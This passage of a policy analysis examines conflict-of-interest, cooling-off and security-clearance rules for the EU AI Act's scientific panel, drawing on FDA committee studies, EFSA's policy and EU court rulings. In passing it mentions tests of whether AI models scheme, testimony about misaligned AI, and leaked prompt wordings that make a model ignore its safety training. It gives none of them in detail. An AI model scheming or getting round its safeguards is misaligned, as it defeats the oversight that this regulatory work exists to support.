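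The third concerns evaluators' interest in the rules themselves. The panel advises the AI Office on how to evaluate models, and organisations that sell or provide evaluations gain when the rules require more evaluation. Apollo, for example, argues for embedded evaluators and hopes to be one. It may well be right, and its proposal would put more demands on AI companies, so ICCL's worry about those companies' influence does not apply. But evaluators are also an industry with an interest in the rules. A panel member who works for an evaluator is well placed to explain what deep access can reveal, but should not have the last word on whether the law should require it.

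A restriction that ended when the employer's agreement did would deal with most of this, but it could still last a long time. If Apollo's pilot began when Apollo announced it, it will end in the middle of March 2027. If a one-year cooling-off period followed, a member from Apollo could not work on tasks about OpenAI until March 2028, less than three months before the panel's term ends. With a three-month period, the member could work on them from June 2027, almost a year before the term ends. If an evaluator signs one agreement after another, even a short cooling-off period would in effect permanently exclude a member from that evaluator from tasks about the largest providers.

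### The AI Office's standard for evaluators

The AI Office is developing its own test of when an evaluator is independent enough. It presented its proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026.

According to the European Commission's report on the workshop, participants gave positive feedback but also raised concerns. They asked for the scoring system to be clarified and suggested how to score financial and management independence. Scoring this independence is difficult because almost every experienced evaluator has some link to a provider, and assessors have to separate the harmless links from the rest. The AI Office had chosen the participants for their experience in evaluating models or their influential writing on the subject, so many of them will presumably be assessed under the system themselves. The AI Office calls the report its current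 view, which may change as the field develops.

The test does not apply to the panel. The AI Office said in its invitation, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), that the workshop would not cover the requirements for panel members or for independent experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate models. There is good reason for separate standards. A provider chooses and engages an external evaluator, so the main danger is that the provider controls the result. A panel member advises the authority that can fine the provider, so they should arguably meet a higher standard.

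Still, the AI Office wants evaluators to be free of managerial, financial and operational influence, and these three categories are also useful for assessing panel members' employers. An academic whose university has no dealings with AI companies would do well on all three, though a lawyer or economist might score poorly on evaluation skills, which matter little for their work on the panel. METR would do well on financial influence, since it takes no payment. Its score on operational influence is harder to predict because Anthropic provides the desks, computers and access, and decides what METR must redact.

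Apollo's score would depend partly on how much of its income comes from a single provider. An evaluator with a budget of €5 million that gets €250,000 from one provider could lose that client and carry on. If it gets €2.5 million from that provider, losing the client might mean dismissing half its staff. A scoring system can distinguish between these cases, but Article 10(2) cannot if it ignores employers' contracts, and the declaration form has no space for amounts. To apply anything like the AI Office's test to a panel member, the Commission would have to ask for the employer's accounts, or at least the share of its income that comes from each provider.

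Anthropic has proposed that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it. The panel's rules do not automatically bar shareholdings, so Anthropic's proposed standard for evaluators is stricter on this point than the EU's standard for its advisers.

The AI Office will discuss embedded evaluators further at another workshop in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November lists questions about publication rights, the grounds on which a provider may redact or delay a report, and whether to require cooling-off periods or rotate individual evaluators. It cites principles published by Apollo and the AI Evaluator Forum as examples of what a proposal could cover. If the Office decides to require a cooling-off period for evaluators, it will have trouble explaining why panel members from the same organisations do not need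 one.

### Donors

Money can also reach experts through philanthropy. Many organisations that study AI risk depend on donations, and some large donors have invested in AI companies. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" after Ahmed reported its AI panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. Bak-Coleman similarly argues that members of the AI Evaluator Forum are substantially tied to the industry through billionaires and their foundations. He says AEF-1 allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

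The panel's declaration form covers only the first step of this chain. Its definition of a "body" includes non-profit organisations, so an applicant whose employer receives a grant from a foundation with an interest in AI must declare the grant. The form does not specifically require anyone to declare what the foundation, or the person behind it, owns, though its catch-all final question might cover those holdings if the applicant knows about them.

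Applicants often will not know what their employer's donors have invested in, and a researcher cannot favour investments without knowing what they are. This weakens the case for treating such grants as conflicts of interest. The direction of any bias is also unclear. A donor with shares in Anthropic gains if regulators are lenient with Anthropic or severe with OpenAI, but may have funded safety research out of a sincere fear of both companies. The appearance of a conflict may still be enough for a court. The Commission could ask each member's employer for a list, short in most cases, of its largest donors and their known stakes in AI companies, and check it when assigning tasks about those companies.

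### Advocacy and known opinions

Some experts work for organisations that campaign. Mantas Mazeika is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), where he has worked on catastrophic risks and on a benchmark for measuring and reducing the malicious use of models. When CAIS announced his appointment in June, it said the panel's mandate fell "squarely" within its objective of turning safety research into governance. In November, CAIS organised a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported.

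A scientist does not become biased because his employer has published an opinion. But Anthropic could ask whether someone from CAIS should be the rapporteur on a task about the company. A finding that Anthropic had managed a risk well might be awkward for CAIS, just as a finding that OpenAI had managed one badly might be awkward for Apollo. The worry here would be that the expert is too harsh, whereas ICCL worried about leniency.

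Such interests matter, at least on paper, since the declaration form includes questions about advocacy posts and expert testimony. Hobbhahn, for example, has spoken about misaligned AI in the US Senate, which he would need to declare if he spoke on behalf of an organisation.

One reply is that a known opinion is not a conflict of interest. The Commission advertised for people with a proven scientific impact, and such people have usually published conclusions. If those conclusions disqualified them, the panel would consist of experts who had never reached any or had kept quiet about them. Unlike a financial interest, an opinion can also change with the evidence. A good scientist who believes that AI models scheme will change her mind if careful tests keep finding that they do not. And the public can read an opinion and take it into account when judging the expert's advice, which is harder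 to do with a grant.

This reply is right about general views. Someone who thinks loss of control over AI is the greatest danger of the century can judge whether a particular test was done competently, and so can someone who thinks the danger is overblown. Treating only one of these views as a bias would tilt the panel toward the other. The better safeguard is for the Commission to assign members who disagree to the same team, which it can do whenever three suitable members are available.

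The argument for letting a member take part is weaker if the member or their employer has already judged the question that the panel must decide. A general belief that AI companies take too many risks doesn't settle whether a particular company broke a particular rule, but a public statement that the company is unsafe comes much closer to doing so. A member who has made such a statement should not be the rapporteur on that company's case, however good their reasons. If only the employer has made it, the reason for standing aside is weaker and depends on the member's job. A researcher who can publish results that contradict the organisation's campaigns has more freedom than its spokesperson, and the Commission can ask which position the member is in.

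## What other advisory bodies show about conflicts and lost expertise

Part of the disagreement between ICCL and Zenner is factual. They differ on how much industry ties distort advice and how many good experts have no such ties. The panel is too new to provide evidence on either question, but drug and food regulators have relied on outside experts for decades, and researchers have studied those experts' ties and votes.

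### How members with ties voted on American drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, and it often asks a committee of outside experts to vote on a drug first. Members declare their financial interests before each meeting, and the FDA can grant a waiver to let someone with a conflict take part. The committees only advise, but Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) found in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* that the FDA acted in line with their recommendations in most cases from 2010 to 2021.

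*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined the records of 221 drug committee meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At least one voter declared a conflict at 73 percent of the meetings, but members stood aside in only about 1 percent of cases. At 76 meetings, the researchers could compare voters' ties with a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 of these meetings and more favourable at eight, but would not have changed the result at any of them.

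The study also compared individual voters at the 23 meetings where the vote was split and someone had a conflict. Those with a conflict were about 10 percent more likely than the others to vote for the drug. Oddly, the effect came from ties to the drug maker's competitors, while ties to the maker had no clear effect. Only 11 meetings were suitable for testing ties to the maker, too few to detect any but a large effect. Lurie and colleagues suggest that the FDA may already have screened out the worst ties to the maker, or that any tie to industry may go with a friendlier attitude to the industry.

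A 2005 meeting outside the study turned out differently. The committee was considering three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93 percent of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56 percent for members without conflicts. Without the paid consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

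*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed a much larger dataset of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. It separated members with ties only to the sponsor (the company whose drug was under review) from members who also had ties to its competitors. It reported results as odds (the chance of a vote for the sponsor divided by the chance of a vote against). The last column of the table converts these odds into percentages for a vote on which members without ties split evenly.

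| Member's ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, compared with members without ties | Chance of voting for the sponsor, if members without ties have a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 times as high | 60% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 times as high (not statistically significant) | 54% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 times as high | 83% |

Ties to one company therefore seem to matter more than ties to several, though the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A statistically significant result for one group and an insignificant one for another do not establish that the groups differ. A real difference would fit Zenner's argument, since a researcher who has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has less reason to favour any one of them.

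The figure for advisory boards may be large because sitting on a board makes an expert loyal, or because the company invites experts who already admire its drug. Either way, a board seat is a useful warning sign, so the Commission could treat a recent seat on one provider's board as more serious than a grant from several providers.

Cooper and Golec's *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) examined the same committees and reached a different conclusion. According to the abstract, there was little significant evidence that members vote in their financial interests. Members' level of expertise and links to advocacy groups predicted their votes better.

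The same two researchers also compared committees' votes with share prices, assuming that investors have a rough idea of whether a drug deserves approval. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reports that committees with conflicts produced only 42 percent of the approvals that surprised the market, although they made up most of the sample. This is a weak test of bias because investors try to predict how a committee will vote, not how it should vote. If they already expect a committee to be biased toward approval, its vote to approve a drug will not surprise them.

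In the same paper, committees whose conflicts favoured the drug recommended approval 80 percent of the time, against 69 percent for committees without conflicts. The FDA approved 90 percent of the drugs reviewed by the first group and 71 percent of those reviewed by the second. These figures are hard to interpret because the makers of good drugs may hire more experts, or the FDA may have followed biased advice. Gaffney points out that the paper did not compare the committees and the FDA drug by drug, or check which drugs later had safety problems.

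The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A typical meeting in the study by Lurie and colleagues had about 13 voters. If three of them had ties only to the sponsor, and each was 60 rather than 50 percent likely to vote in its favor, the sponsor would gain 0.3 votes on average. An effect this small could be real and still almost never change a result.

The same calculation casts doubt on abstention as a remedy for leniency on the AI panel. Suppose that an alert is justified, that members without ties have a 60 percent chance of supporting it, and that ten members have ties only to the company concerned. A bias as large as the one Pham-Kanter found for such ties would lower each of the ten members' chance of supporting the alert to about 50 percent, so the alert would lose one vote on average. If the Commission made all ten abstain and abstentions counted against the alert,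 it would lose six. Even if the ten were as biased as advisory board members, letting them vote would lose the alert fewer than four votes.

That reasoning does not apply to a rapporteur, who can decide what evidence the others see. None of these studies measured that kind of influence. The FDA says that a member's main contribution is to the discussion, which vote counts leave out.

### Ties through charities and patient groups

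Committee members who do not seem to have industry ties can still have indirect ones through advocacy groups. FDA committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, checked which advocacy groups these representatives were active in at the time of 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022, and which companies funded the groups. At 38 percent of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group that received money from drug companies. At 11 percent, at least one was active in a group that received money from the sponsor of the product under review.

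The researchers did not test whether these ties affected votes, and they probably missed some because they relied on what groups publish about their donors. But the finding complicates the case for broad membership, since adding people from civil society to an expert panel may bring in fewer direct ties to industry and more indirect ones, which are harder to see.

Kanter and Mankowitz think the FDA's form may be partly to blame. The section that covers such ties is called "Other Involvements", takes up about 2 percent of the form, and does not mention organisations. The AI panel's form is better on this point because applicants must declare support from non-profits. The American form is stricter in another respect, because it covers financial interests that members are currently negotiating, according to Lurie and colleagues. This would apply to an expert in talks about a job with an AI company.

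### Whether equally good experts without conflicts exist

The best evidence on whether a regulator can replace experts who have ties comes from the same American committees. In *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*, a 2007 study for the FDA, Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta scored the expertise of 124 members at 16 meetings on a scale from 0 to 1. They gave equal weight to years of experience, years of clinical practice, number of publications and how often other researchers cited them. The 32 members with conflict-of-interest waivers averaged 0.40, and the 92 without averaged 0.31, a difference equivalent to about 260 publications.

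This supports Zenner's claim that expertise and industry ties go together. However, half of the score measures career length, which is a poor guide to knowledge of the newest AI models. There was also no link between expertise and the dollar value of a member's conflicts, so the FDA could have refused waivers for the largest conflicts without disproportionately losing its most expert members.

The researchers then tried to replace 17 members with waivers at the four meetings that had the most such members. In about 88 hours they found 70 candidates, whose average score of 0.54 was well above that of the members with waivers. FDA staff searched the candidates' publications for declared interests. Thirty candidates had stated that they had no conflicts, which was enough to replace the 17 members in every field except pharmacology.

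Even so, Ackerley and colleagues called the prospect of a committee without conflicts "speculative". Nobody had asked the 70 whether they were willing to serve, and the search was unreliable. When FDA staff ran it on the 17 people already known to have conflicts, it found published statements from three of them that they had none. If the search made this mistake equally often among the 70 candidates, only about 21 of them were free of conflicts.

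Public interest groups drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. Several of them wrote to the head of the FDA that the agency could easily find qualified experts without conflicts, according to FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007). Their reading is at least as fair as the FDA's, since a few days of searching produced more than one apparently suitable candidate per seat for the four meetings that were hardest to fill.

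The differences between fields matter more for the AI panel than the total. Ten of the 16 candidates in clinical neurology said they had no conflicts, compared with two of the 12 in pharmacology and clinical pharmacology. Committees also varied by field in the study by Lurie and colleagues, where conflicts affected 10 percent of appearances on the reproductive health committee and 51 percent on the anaesthetics committee. Seven of the 16 committees kept the figure at or below 20 percent, which the researchers took as a sign that effort can limit conflicts. Testing advanced AI models is probably closer to pharmacology, because companies make what is being studied and control much of the access to it.

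How an agency recruits also affects whom it finds. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *FDA Advisory Committees* that FDA officials considered word of mouth their most effective recruitment method, although it could produce only a limited number of names. The GAO thought wider outreach might have helped. The Commission started from a better position because it recruited through an open call.

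An act of Congress, presumably the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, effectively removed members with financial conflicts from the FDA's drug advisory committees. Cooper and Golec found that members' average expertise then dropped sharply and that votes for approval became more common. If industry ties had been the main source of bias toward drug companies, such votes should have become rarer. But the study compares the committees before and after the act, and other things may also have changed, such as which drugs came up for review. Congress later relaxed the rules.

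Many FDA advisers seem to have shared Zenner's priorities. In *Conflicted scientists* (McComas et al., 2005), they seemed more troubled by colleagues who lacked expertise than by colleagues with minor conflicts of interest. They had an obvious personal stake in the question, but they had also worked with both kinds of colleague.

### What happened when the EU's food safety agency tightened its rules

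The closest European precedent is the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the Commission on the safety of food, pesticides and genetically modified organisms. It runs panels of outside scientists and has had a long dispute with campaigners over the scientists' ties to industry. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Recruitment errors* (2017), almost 60 percent of EFSA's experts in 2013 had direct or indirect financial interests in companies whose products it assessed. By then EFSA had barred 85 experts under rules from 2011 and 2012, according to EPHA, a European public health alliance. The agency and its critics evidently defined conflicts of interest differently.

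EFSA adopted much stricter rules in 2017 and 2018 and kept their main features when it revised its policy in 2024. The table compares EFSA's current policy with the rules for the AI panel.

| Interest | EFSA's policy | The AI panel's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Current job at an affected company | Bars the expert | Bar the expert, if the company is a provider |
| Shares in an affected company | Bars the expert, whatever the amount | Require a declaration above €10,000 or at 5 percent of votes, and leave the rest to the Commission |
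| Recent job or consultancy in the group's subject | Bars the expert for two years after it ends | Require a declaration for five years, and leave the rest to the Commission |
| Private research funding | Allows up to 25 percent of the expert's relevant research budget | Require a declaration, without a limit |
| Income from interested companies | Requires the expert to state its share of annual earnings | Do not ask for amounts |
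| Expert with a conflict | Allows rare waivers for smaller groups, but never as chair, vice-chair or rapporteur | Allow appointment with restrictions, and do not rule out a role as rapporteur |

The policy settles several points that ICCL left open, such as how large a grant must be to count and how long a past job should matter. It is strictest about current jobs and shares, and it allows some research grants.

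Economisti Associati's *Review of the Decision of the Executive Director* (2021) examined how EFSA's conflict-of-interest rules worked from July 2018 to the end of 2020. EFSA reportedly had to treat as many as 30 percent of experts as ineligible in fields closely tied to industry, such as genetically modified organisms and flavourings, and about 20 percent in other fields. It made up for part of the loss by inviting specialists to hearings and hiring contractors, and the reviewers found no decline in the quality of its scientific work.

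That result is encouraging for ICCL, but the evidence for it is limited. Twelve of the reviewers' 19 interviewees worked for EFSA, and their survey drew only 22 responses, all from EFSA staff. The percentages may also be too low, because experts who knew they would fail had little reason to apply.

If a similar rule excluded 30 percent of the AI panel's candidates, a specialty with 12 qualified people would have about eight left, enough for two teams of three. The share excluded could be larger in AI, where a handful of companies have ties to so much of the field. The AI panel would also find it harder to make up for missing specialists, because outsiders at its hearings cannot see the provider's documents.

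The stricter rules do not seem to have put scientists off in the longer run. EFSA (2024) says it attracted 40 percent more candidates for its latest panels than in 2017, and 180 experts joined in July 2024. According to EFSA's slides on the renewal, the shortlist of suitable candidates grew by 60 percent and about half of those nominated were new. Universities and public bodies employed 92 percent of them, which fits ICCL's belief that publicly funded academics can fill such panels. The rise shows that strict rules and good recruitment can go together, but not that scientists liked the rules, because EFSA also promoted the call and extended the deadline by two weeks.

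The rules did not end the dispute either. In *Conflicts of interest taint the independence of EFSA* (2024), Testbiotech complained that the new panel on genetically modified organisms included many researchers who develop such plants, some with links to industry. EFSA's rules on financial interests do little about scientists whose careers depend on a technology's success. The AI panel has the same problem with researchers who build AI systems, and perhaps with those who built their careers on warning about them.

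EFSA checks most interests against the subject of the group an expert will join, not against everything the agency does. The European Parliament has criticised this as too narrow. A study for the Parliament, *Independence and transparency policies of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)* (Vos, Volpato and Bellenghi, 2023), warned that a wider check might conflict with scientific excellence. The AI panel is a single body of 60 experts, so the nearest equivalent would be to check their interests against each task.

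### What the EU's courts require

The case behind ICCL's warning about court challenges is C-291/22 P, *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA*, decided in March 2024. EMA is the European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines before the Commission decides whether to authorise them.

D & A Pharma applied to sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. An EMA committee gave a negative opinion, and the company asked it to reconsider. The committee consulted a group of outside experts and reached the same conclusion, so the Commission refused authorisation in July 2020. The company complained that experts in the process had conflicts of interest. *CJEU Case C-291/22 P / Judgment*, a record of the case by the EU rights agency FRA, shows that the dispute was partly about experts' work for the pharmaceutical industry and on rival products.

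The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, dismissed the company's case, but the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the Commission's refusal. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024), one member of the expert group had a conflict of interest, which was a serious flaw in the procedure. EMA could not avoid its duty by requiring the company to prove that the member was biased. The General Court's reading of EMA's conflict policy was also incompatible with the principle of objective impartiality.

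Objective impartiality concerns how a procedure looks from outside, regardless of anyone's motives. Global Compliance News' *EU Court of Justice requires EMA to conduct a more thorough check* (2024) explains that one member's conflict of interest is enough to compromise the whole committee, even if the conflict arises only from an overlap of functions and the member behaved properly. A conflict involving an outside expert whom the committee consults can compromise it in the same way.

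Besides the conflict, the procedure was defective because EMA convened an ad hoc group when the company had asked for its standing group on psychiatry. The judgment annulled the refusal but did not approve the drug, so the Commission had to deal with the application again.

The Court had been less demanding in June 2023, in C-6/21 P, a case about the cancer drug Aplidin. The Commission had refused to authorise the drug after a negative opinion from EMA's committee, and the drug's maker, Pharma Mar, challenged the impartiality of experts who worked at a university hospital. The General Court ruled for the company. IEU Monitoring (2023) reports that the Court of Justice found the General Court had wrongly treated these experts like employees of a pharmaceutical company.

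That ruling helps the AI panel's many academics. A university that takes a grant from an AI company or builds an AI tool does not obviously make every scientist it employs an industry employee. The judgment concerned medicines, so it applies only by analogy, but it supports a sensible reading of the ban on working for a provider. An expert's own work for a competitor is a much more serious conflict of interest, as *D & A Pharma* shows.

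The Commission could not defend itself simply by saying that the AI panel only advises. The expert group in *D & A Pharma* advised a committee that itself only advised the Commission, yet the flaw still made the final decision unlawful. The right to impartial treatment comes from Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds the Commission when it deals with AI models as well as drugs.

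A better defence would be that the Commission had decided independently. EMA's opinion is a required step in authorising a medicine, but the AI Office can investigate a model without an alert from the panel. If the Office gathered its own evidence and reached its own conclusions after an alert, a conflict of interest on the panel might not have affected the decision. The defence would be much weaker if the Office copied the rapporteur's analysis into a decision to fine the provider. The Commission therefore has a legal reason to check the panel's work thoroughly, although this takes up some of the time the panel was supposed to save.

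A large majority of members without conflicts would give the panel only limited protection. One person with a conflict was enough in *D & A Pharma*, and a court might well take the same view of a conflicted rapporteur whose analysis 40 other members had relied on. It would probably be more lenient if the conflict involved an ordinary member among 60, but the ruling does not establish that.

The test is hardest to meet where experts are few. In an analysis of the judgment, Lexis+ expects problems with rare diseases, because there are few well-qualified specialists and most of them inevitably work for drug companies. The field of loss of control over AI models may have a similar problem. Economisti Associati noted in 2021 that EU law was beginning to enforce impartiality regardless of what an agency's own rules allowed, and that interests in rival products were a neglected risk. The Commission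 therefore cannot protect itself just by following its own guidance on conflicts.

### Two other appointments in AI

Not all public bodies choosing advisers on AI have followed the food and medicines agencies. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. Under General Assembly resolution 79/325 of August 2025, the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends candidates, and the Assembly appoints the members. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation.

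The EU has no equivalent of the UN's limit on affiliations, which would have prevented the three current members of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre from all joining the EU's panel. However, the UN relies mainly on disclosure to handle financial conflicts, and this did not prevent the ties to donors that Ahmed reported. Conflicts of interest also have smaller consequences on the UN's panel, because it writes reports and has no part in imposing fines.

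A more awkward comparison is the Commission's choice of Snabe, who chairs Siemens's supervisory board, as its envoy for industrial AI. Haeck (2026) noted in *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* that the appointment came weeks after Siemens helped secure a rollback of the EU's AI rules.

Four campaign groups, including Transparency International EU and Corporate Europe Observatory, asked the Commission to revoke the appointment. They objected to his post at Siemens and to his seats on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies power equipment to data centres, and the investment fund Temasek. A campaigner at Corporate Europe Observatory also said the appointee owned millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies. The Good Lobby's *The 1st EU's AI envoy has a conflict of interest* argued that the Commission's own rules require it to make sure that a special adviser's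 outside activities do not conflict with the job.

The Commission replied publicly that it had put "robust safeguards" in place. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026), Snabe would suspend his roles at Google Cloud and the software company C3.ai until his term ends in March 2027. He did not have to leave Siemens, but Cuomo (2026) reports that he would attend fewer board meetings, which the Commission considered enough to resolve the matter.

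*TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) reports that the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry on 10 September. The campaigners had still not received a direct reply by then, and the Ombudsman asked the Commission to give them one.

Snabe probably could not have joined the scientific panel on the same terms. Siemens sells AI products and is probably a provider, and its paid chairman would have trouble showing that he had no contract with the company. The difference is defensible because an envoy who promotes AI in industry needs contacts there, while the panel helps to police AI companies. But the safeguards have a weakness, because suspending a role for nine months does little to remove the interest if the adviser expects to return to it.

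### Why AI may be different

The American studies count committee votes, each on a question about a single drug whose sponsor has an obvious stake. Most of the AI panel's work involves no vote, but ties could still affect it. The studies also compare members who have ties with members who don't, but they don't establish which group was right about the drug.

Access to evidence also differs between drugs and AI. A company that wants to sell a drug must submit its trial results to the regulator, so experts with no link to the company can judge them. A few AI companies hold most of the information about their unreleased models and decide which outsiders see it. Excluding everyone who has worked with these companies would therefore deprive the panel of more knowledge than a drug committee loses by excluding paid consultants.

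Cooling-off periods also lose more expertise in a field where knowledge dates so quickly. A toxicologist who left a food company two years ago is probably still nearly up to date, but an AI researcher who left a laboratory then is not. EFSA's cooling-off period might suit former executives and shareholders, but a shorter one for other experts, limited to tasks about their former employer, would keep more of the current knowledge that Zenner wants.

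The Commission could eventually produce better evidence by recording each member's votes on alerts and publishing them next to the member's declared interests. Ten alerts would yield at most 600 votes, compared with 15,739 in Pham-Kanter's study, so only a large bias would be detectable. The COX-2 meeting suggests that a bias that large is possible.

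## Who may see confidential and classified information

When the Commission picks members for a task, it must consider "security concerns" as well as conflicts of interest. The Implementing Regulation does not define "security concerns", whereas the call defines conflicts of interest and there is a form for declaring them.

### What "security concerns" can mean

*Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/443* (2015), which sets out the European Commission's general security rules, comes closest to defining a security risk. It describes one as a combination of the level of threat, the level of vulnerability and the possible impact. The rules protect people as well as information and computer systems, and their preamble lists terrorism, cyberattacks and political and commercial espionage as major threats.

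The panel's most common concern will probably be trade secrets, such as how a provider trained its model. Unpublished weaknesses are more dangerous, because if a certain wording reliably makes a model ignore its safety training, criminals could use it the day it leaked. Some evidence is itself hazardous. An evaluator may have to write down the correct steps for growing a virus to show that a model can help someone do it. A member state might also share classified intelligence about how a hostile group uses a model.

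Outsiders may also put pressure on the experts. A company might hint at a job offer or a lawsuit, and a foreign state might threaten a member's relatives. The AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, forbids members to take instructions from anyone, but that does little to protect someone under threat.

An official who writes only "security concerns" in an expert's file could mean that the expert is careless or that the expert is under threat. A careless expert should not receive secret files, while an expert under threat needs protection and may have done nothing wrong.

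### Duties that apply to every member

According to the European Commission, all 60 members signed a declaration of confidentiality before starting work. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also binds them to professional secrecy, which continues after they leave the panel.

Decision 2015/443 has a category for sensitive non-classified information, which includes anything covered by professional secrecy. Only people who need to know this information may receive it, but they do not need a security clearance. Most documents from providers probably fall into this category, so a panel member could read a company's most sensitive test results without being vetted by a national authority.

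The Commission can dismiss a panel member who leaks information, but its disciplinary rules are written for EU staff and have little effect on outside experts such as university professors. Any penalty beyond the loss of a part-time advisory post would depend largely on national law, and so could vary by country.

Under Decision 2015/443, the European Commission's authorised security staff may also look into the background of anyone with access to the Commission's information, using any source available to it. Applicants to the panel might not have expected this, because the privacy statement in the Commission's call mentioned checks of public information but did not mention security.

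The call also did not make a security clearance a condition of admission. The European Commission (2026) did require an EU SECRET clearance when it advertised in June for a national expert on Earth-observation satellites. The difference is reasonable, since much of the panel's work involves no classified material and a clearance requirement would have put off good applicants. But the Commission therefore appointed 60 advisers without making sure that any of them was allowed to read classified documents.

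### Documents from a provider

Before reading documents the Commission has obtained for the panel, the rapporteur must also declare that the team will use them only for the stated purpose and describe how it will keep them confidential (Article 17 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation). The AI Office then opens access through a secure channel for a limited time, which it can extend for good reason.

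The AI Office can refuse access if the rapporteur's submission gives it grounds to expect a risk to data security or confidentiality. The refusal must rest on what the rapporteur submitted, so general security concerns are not enough. For example, the AI Office could refuse access because the rapporteur plans to keep the files on a shared university drive, but not because of the rapporteur's nationality or an article in which the rapporteur criticised the AI Office. The rapporteur could correct a poor plan and try again, since the Implementing Regulation does not rule out a second attempt.

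Article 7 gives the Commission a much broader power at an earlier stage. If officials have a vague worry about someone, they can appoint another rapporteur without having to justify a refusal under Article 17.

Article 17 also has a gap, because it calls for a declaration and a plan only from the rapporteur, although two contributors may read the same documents. Recital 12 calls for a declaration from all the "requesting members", including the contributors. The AI Office would be wise to follow the recital, because a leak from a contributor would be as harmful as one from the rapporteur.

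Providers have a serious argument against ICCL's request to delete the references to trade secrets. Panel members return to universities and testing organisations that may work with a provider's rivals, and a court cannot undo the disclosure once a competitor has learned a training method. But a company can also call a document a trade secret because its contents are embarrassing.

The rules protect trade secrets both when the AI Office decides whether to request a document and when it restricts who can read it. Restricting readers does less harm to the panel's work, because three people with proper safeguards can read a secret and still give sound advice, but nobody can take into account the contents of a document that the Commission never requested.

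The Secretariat must publish the panel's opinions unless doing so would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". The Implementing Regulation does not define these strategic interests. The Commission could follow METR's practice at Anthropic and publish a shortened opinion that states what kind of evidence is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it.

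### Clearances for classified information

EU classified information is subject to stricter rules. *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/444* divides it into four levels according to the harm a leak could do. *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2019/1961* adds tests for the two middle levels. For example, information should be classified as at least SECRET if its disclosure could "threaten life directly", and at least CONFIDENTIAL if it could "facilitate serious crime". The AI examples in the table are illustrations based on these definitions and tests.

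| Level | Possible effect of a leak on the EU or a member state | Example from AI | Clearance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOP SECRET | Exceptionally grave prejudice to essential interests | Unlikely in the panel's work | Yes |
| SECRET | Serious harm to essential interests | Correct instructions from a model for making a pathogen | Yes |
| CONFIDENTIAL | Harm to essential interests | A working way around a model's safeguards against fraud | Yes |
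| RESTRICTED | Disadvantage to their interests | A timetable for unannounced tests of models | No |

At every level, the reader must need the information for a task and must have had a security briefing, even if they hold a clearance.

Only public bodies such as EU institutions, states and international organisations can classify files under these rules, so a provider cannot classify its own. The AI Office, as part of the Commission, can classify the documents it creates, which gives it another way to limit the number of readers. An analysis that combines several sources may need a higher classification than any one of them, so a rapporteur could write a summary that a contributor with a lower clearance is not allowed to read.

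The body that created a classified document keeps control of it. Under its Decision 2019/1961, the European Commission needs that body's written consent before disclosing a CONFIDENTIAL or SECRET document to an outside party within the EU. If panel members count as outside parties, a member state that supplied classified intelligence about a model could decide whether they see that intelligence.

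A person being vetted must consent in writing and fill in a questionnaire. The authorities of a member state then investigate the person's loyalty, trustworthiness and reliability under national law. If the result is favourable, the Commission's security authority can authorise a member of staff to see classified information for up to five years. Anyone may decline the investigation, but then cannot take on tasks that require access at CONFIDENTIAL level or above.

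The rules for CONFIDENTIAL and SECRET documents give access to vetted officials, temporary and contract staff, and experts on secondment from member states. Panel members belong to none of these groups. The rules exclude trainees, and they exclude all other personnel unless the security authority allows an exception.

The rules are clearer for classified meetings, which outsiders can attend if they show proof of a security clearance. Drafting a classified opinion would be harder, because staff may not email a CONFIDENTIAL or SECRET document or open it on a personal device, and must store it in a strong room or security container. If the same rules apply to panel members, a researcher in Tallinn might have to travel to a secure site for each day of work.

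### How long a clearance takes

Decision 2015/444 sets no deadline for a national investigation, and its renewal provisions suggest that some are very slow. The European Commission can extend an existing authorisation for up to 12 months while it waits for the national authority to answer. If the authority still hasn't answered by then, the Commission must move the person to other duties.

In exceptional circumstances, the Commission's security authority can grant temporary access after preliminary checks. This access lasts six months at most, cannot be repeated and does not cover TOP SECRET information. It could help in an emergency, if the authority is willing to grant it to someone not on the Commission's staff.

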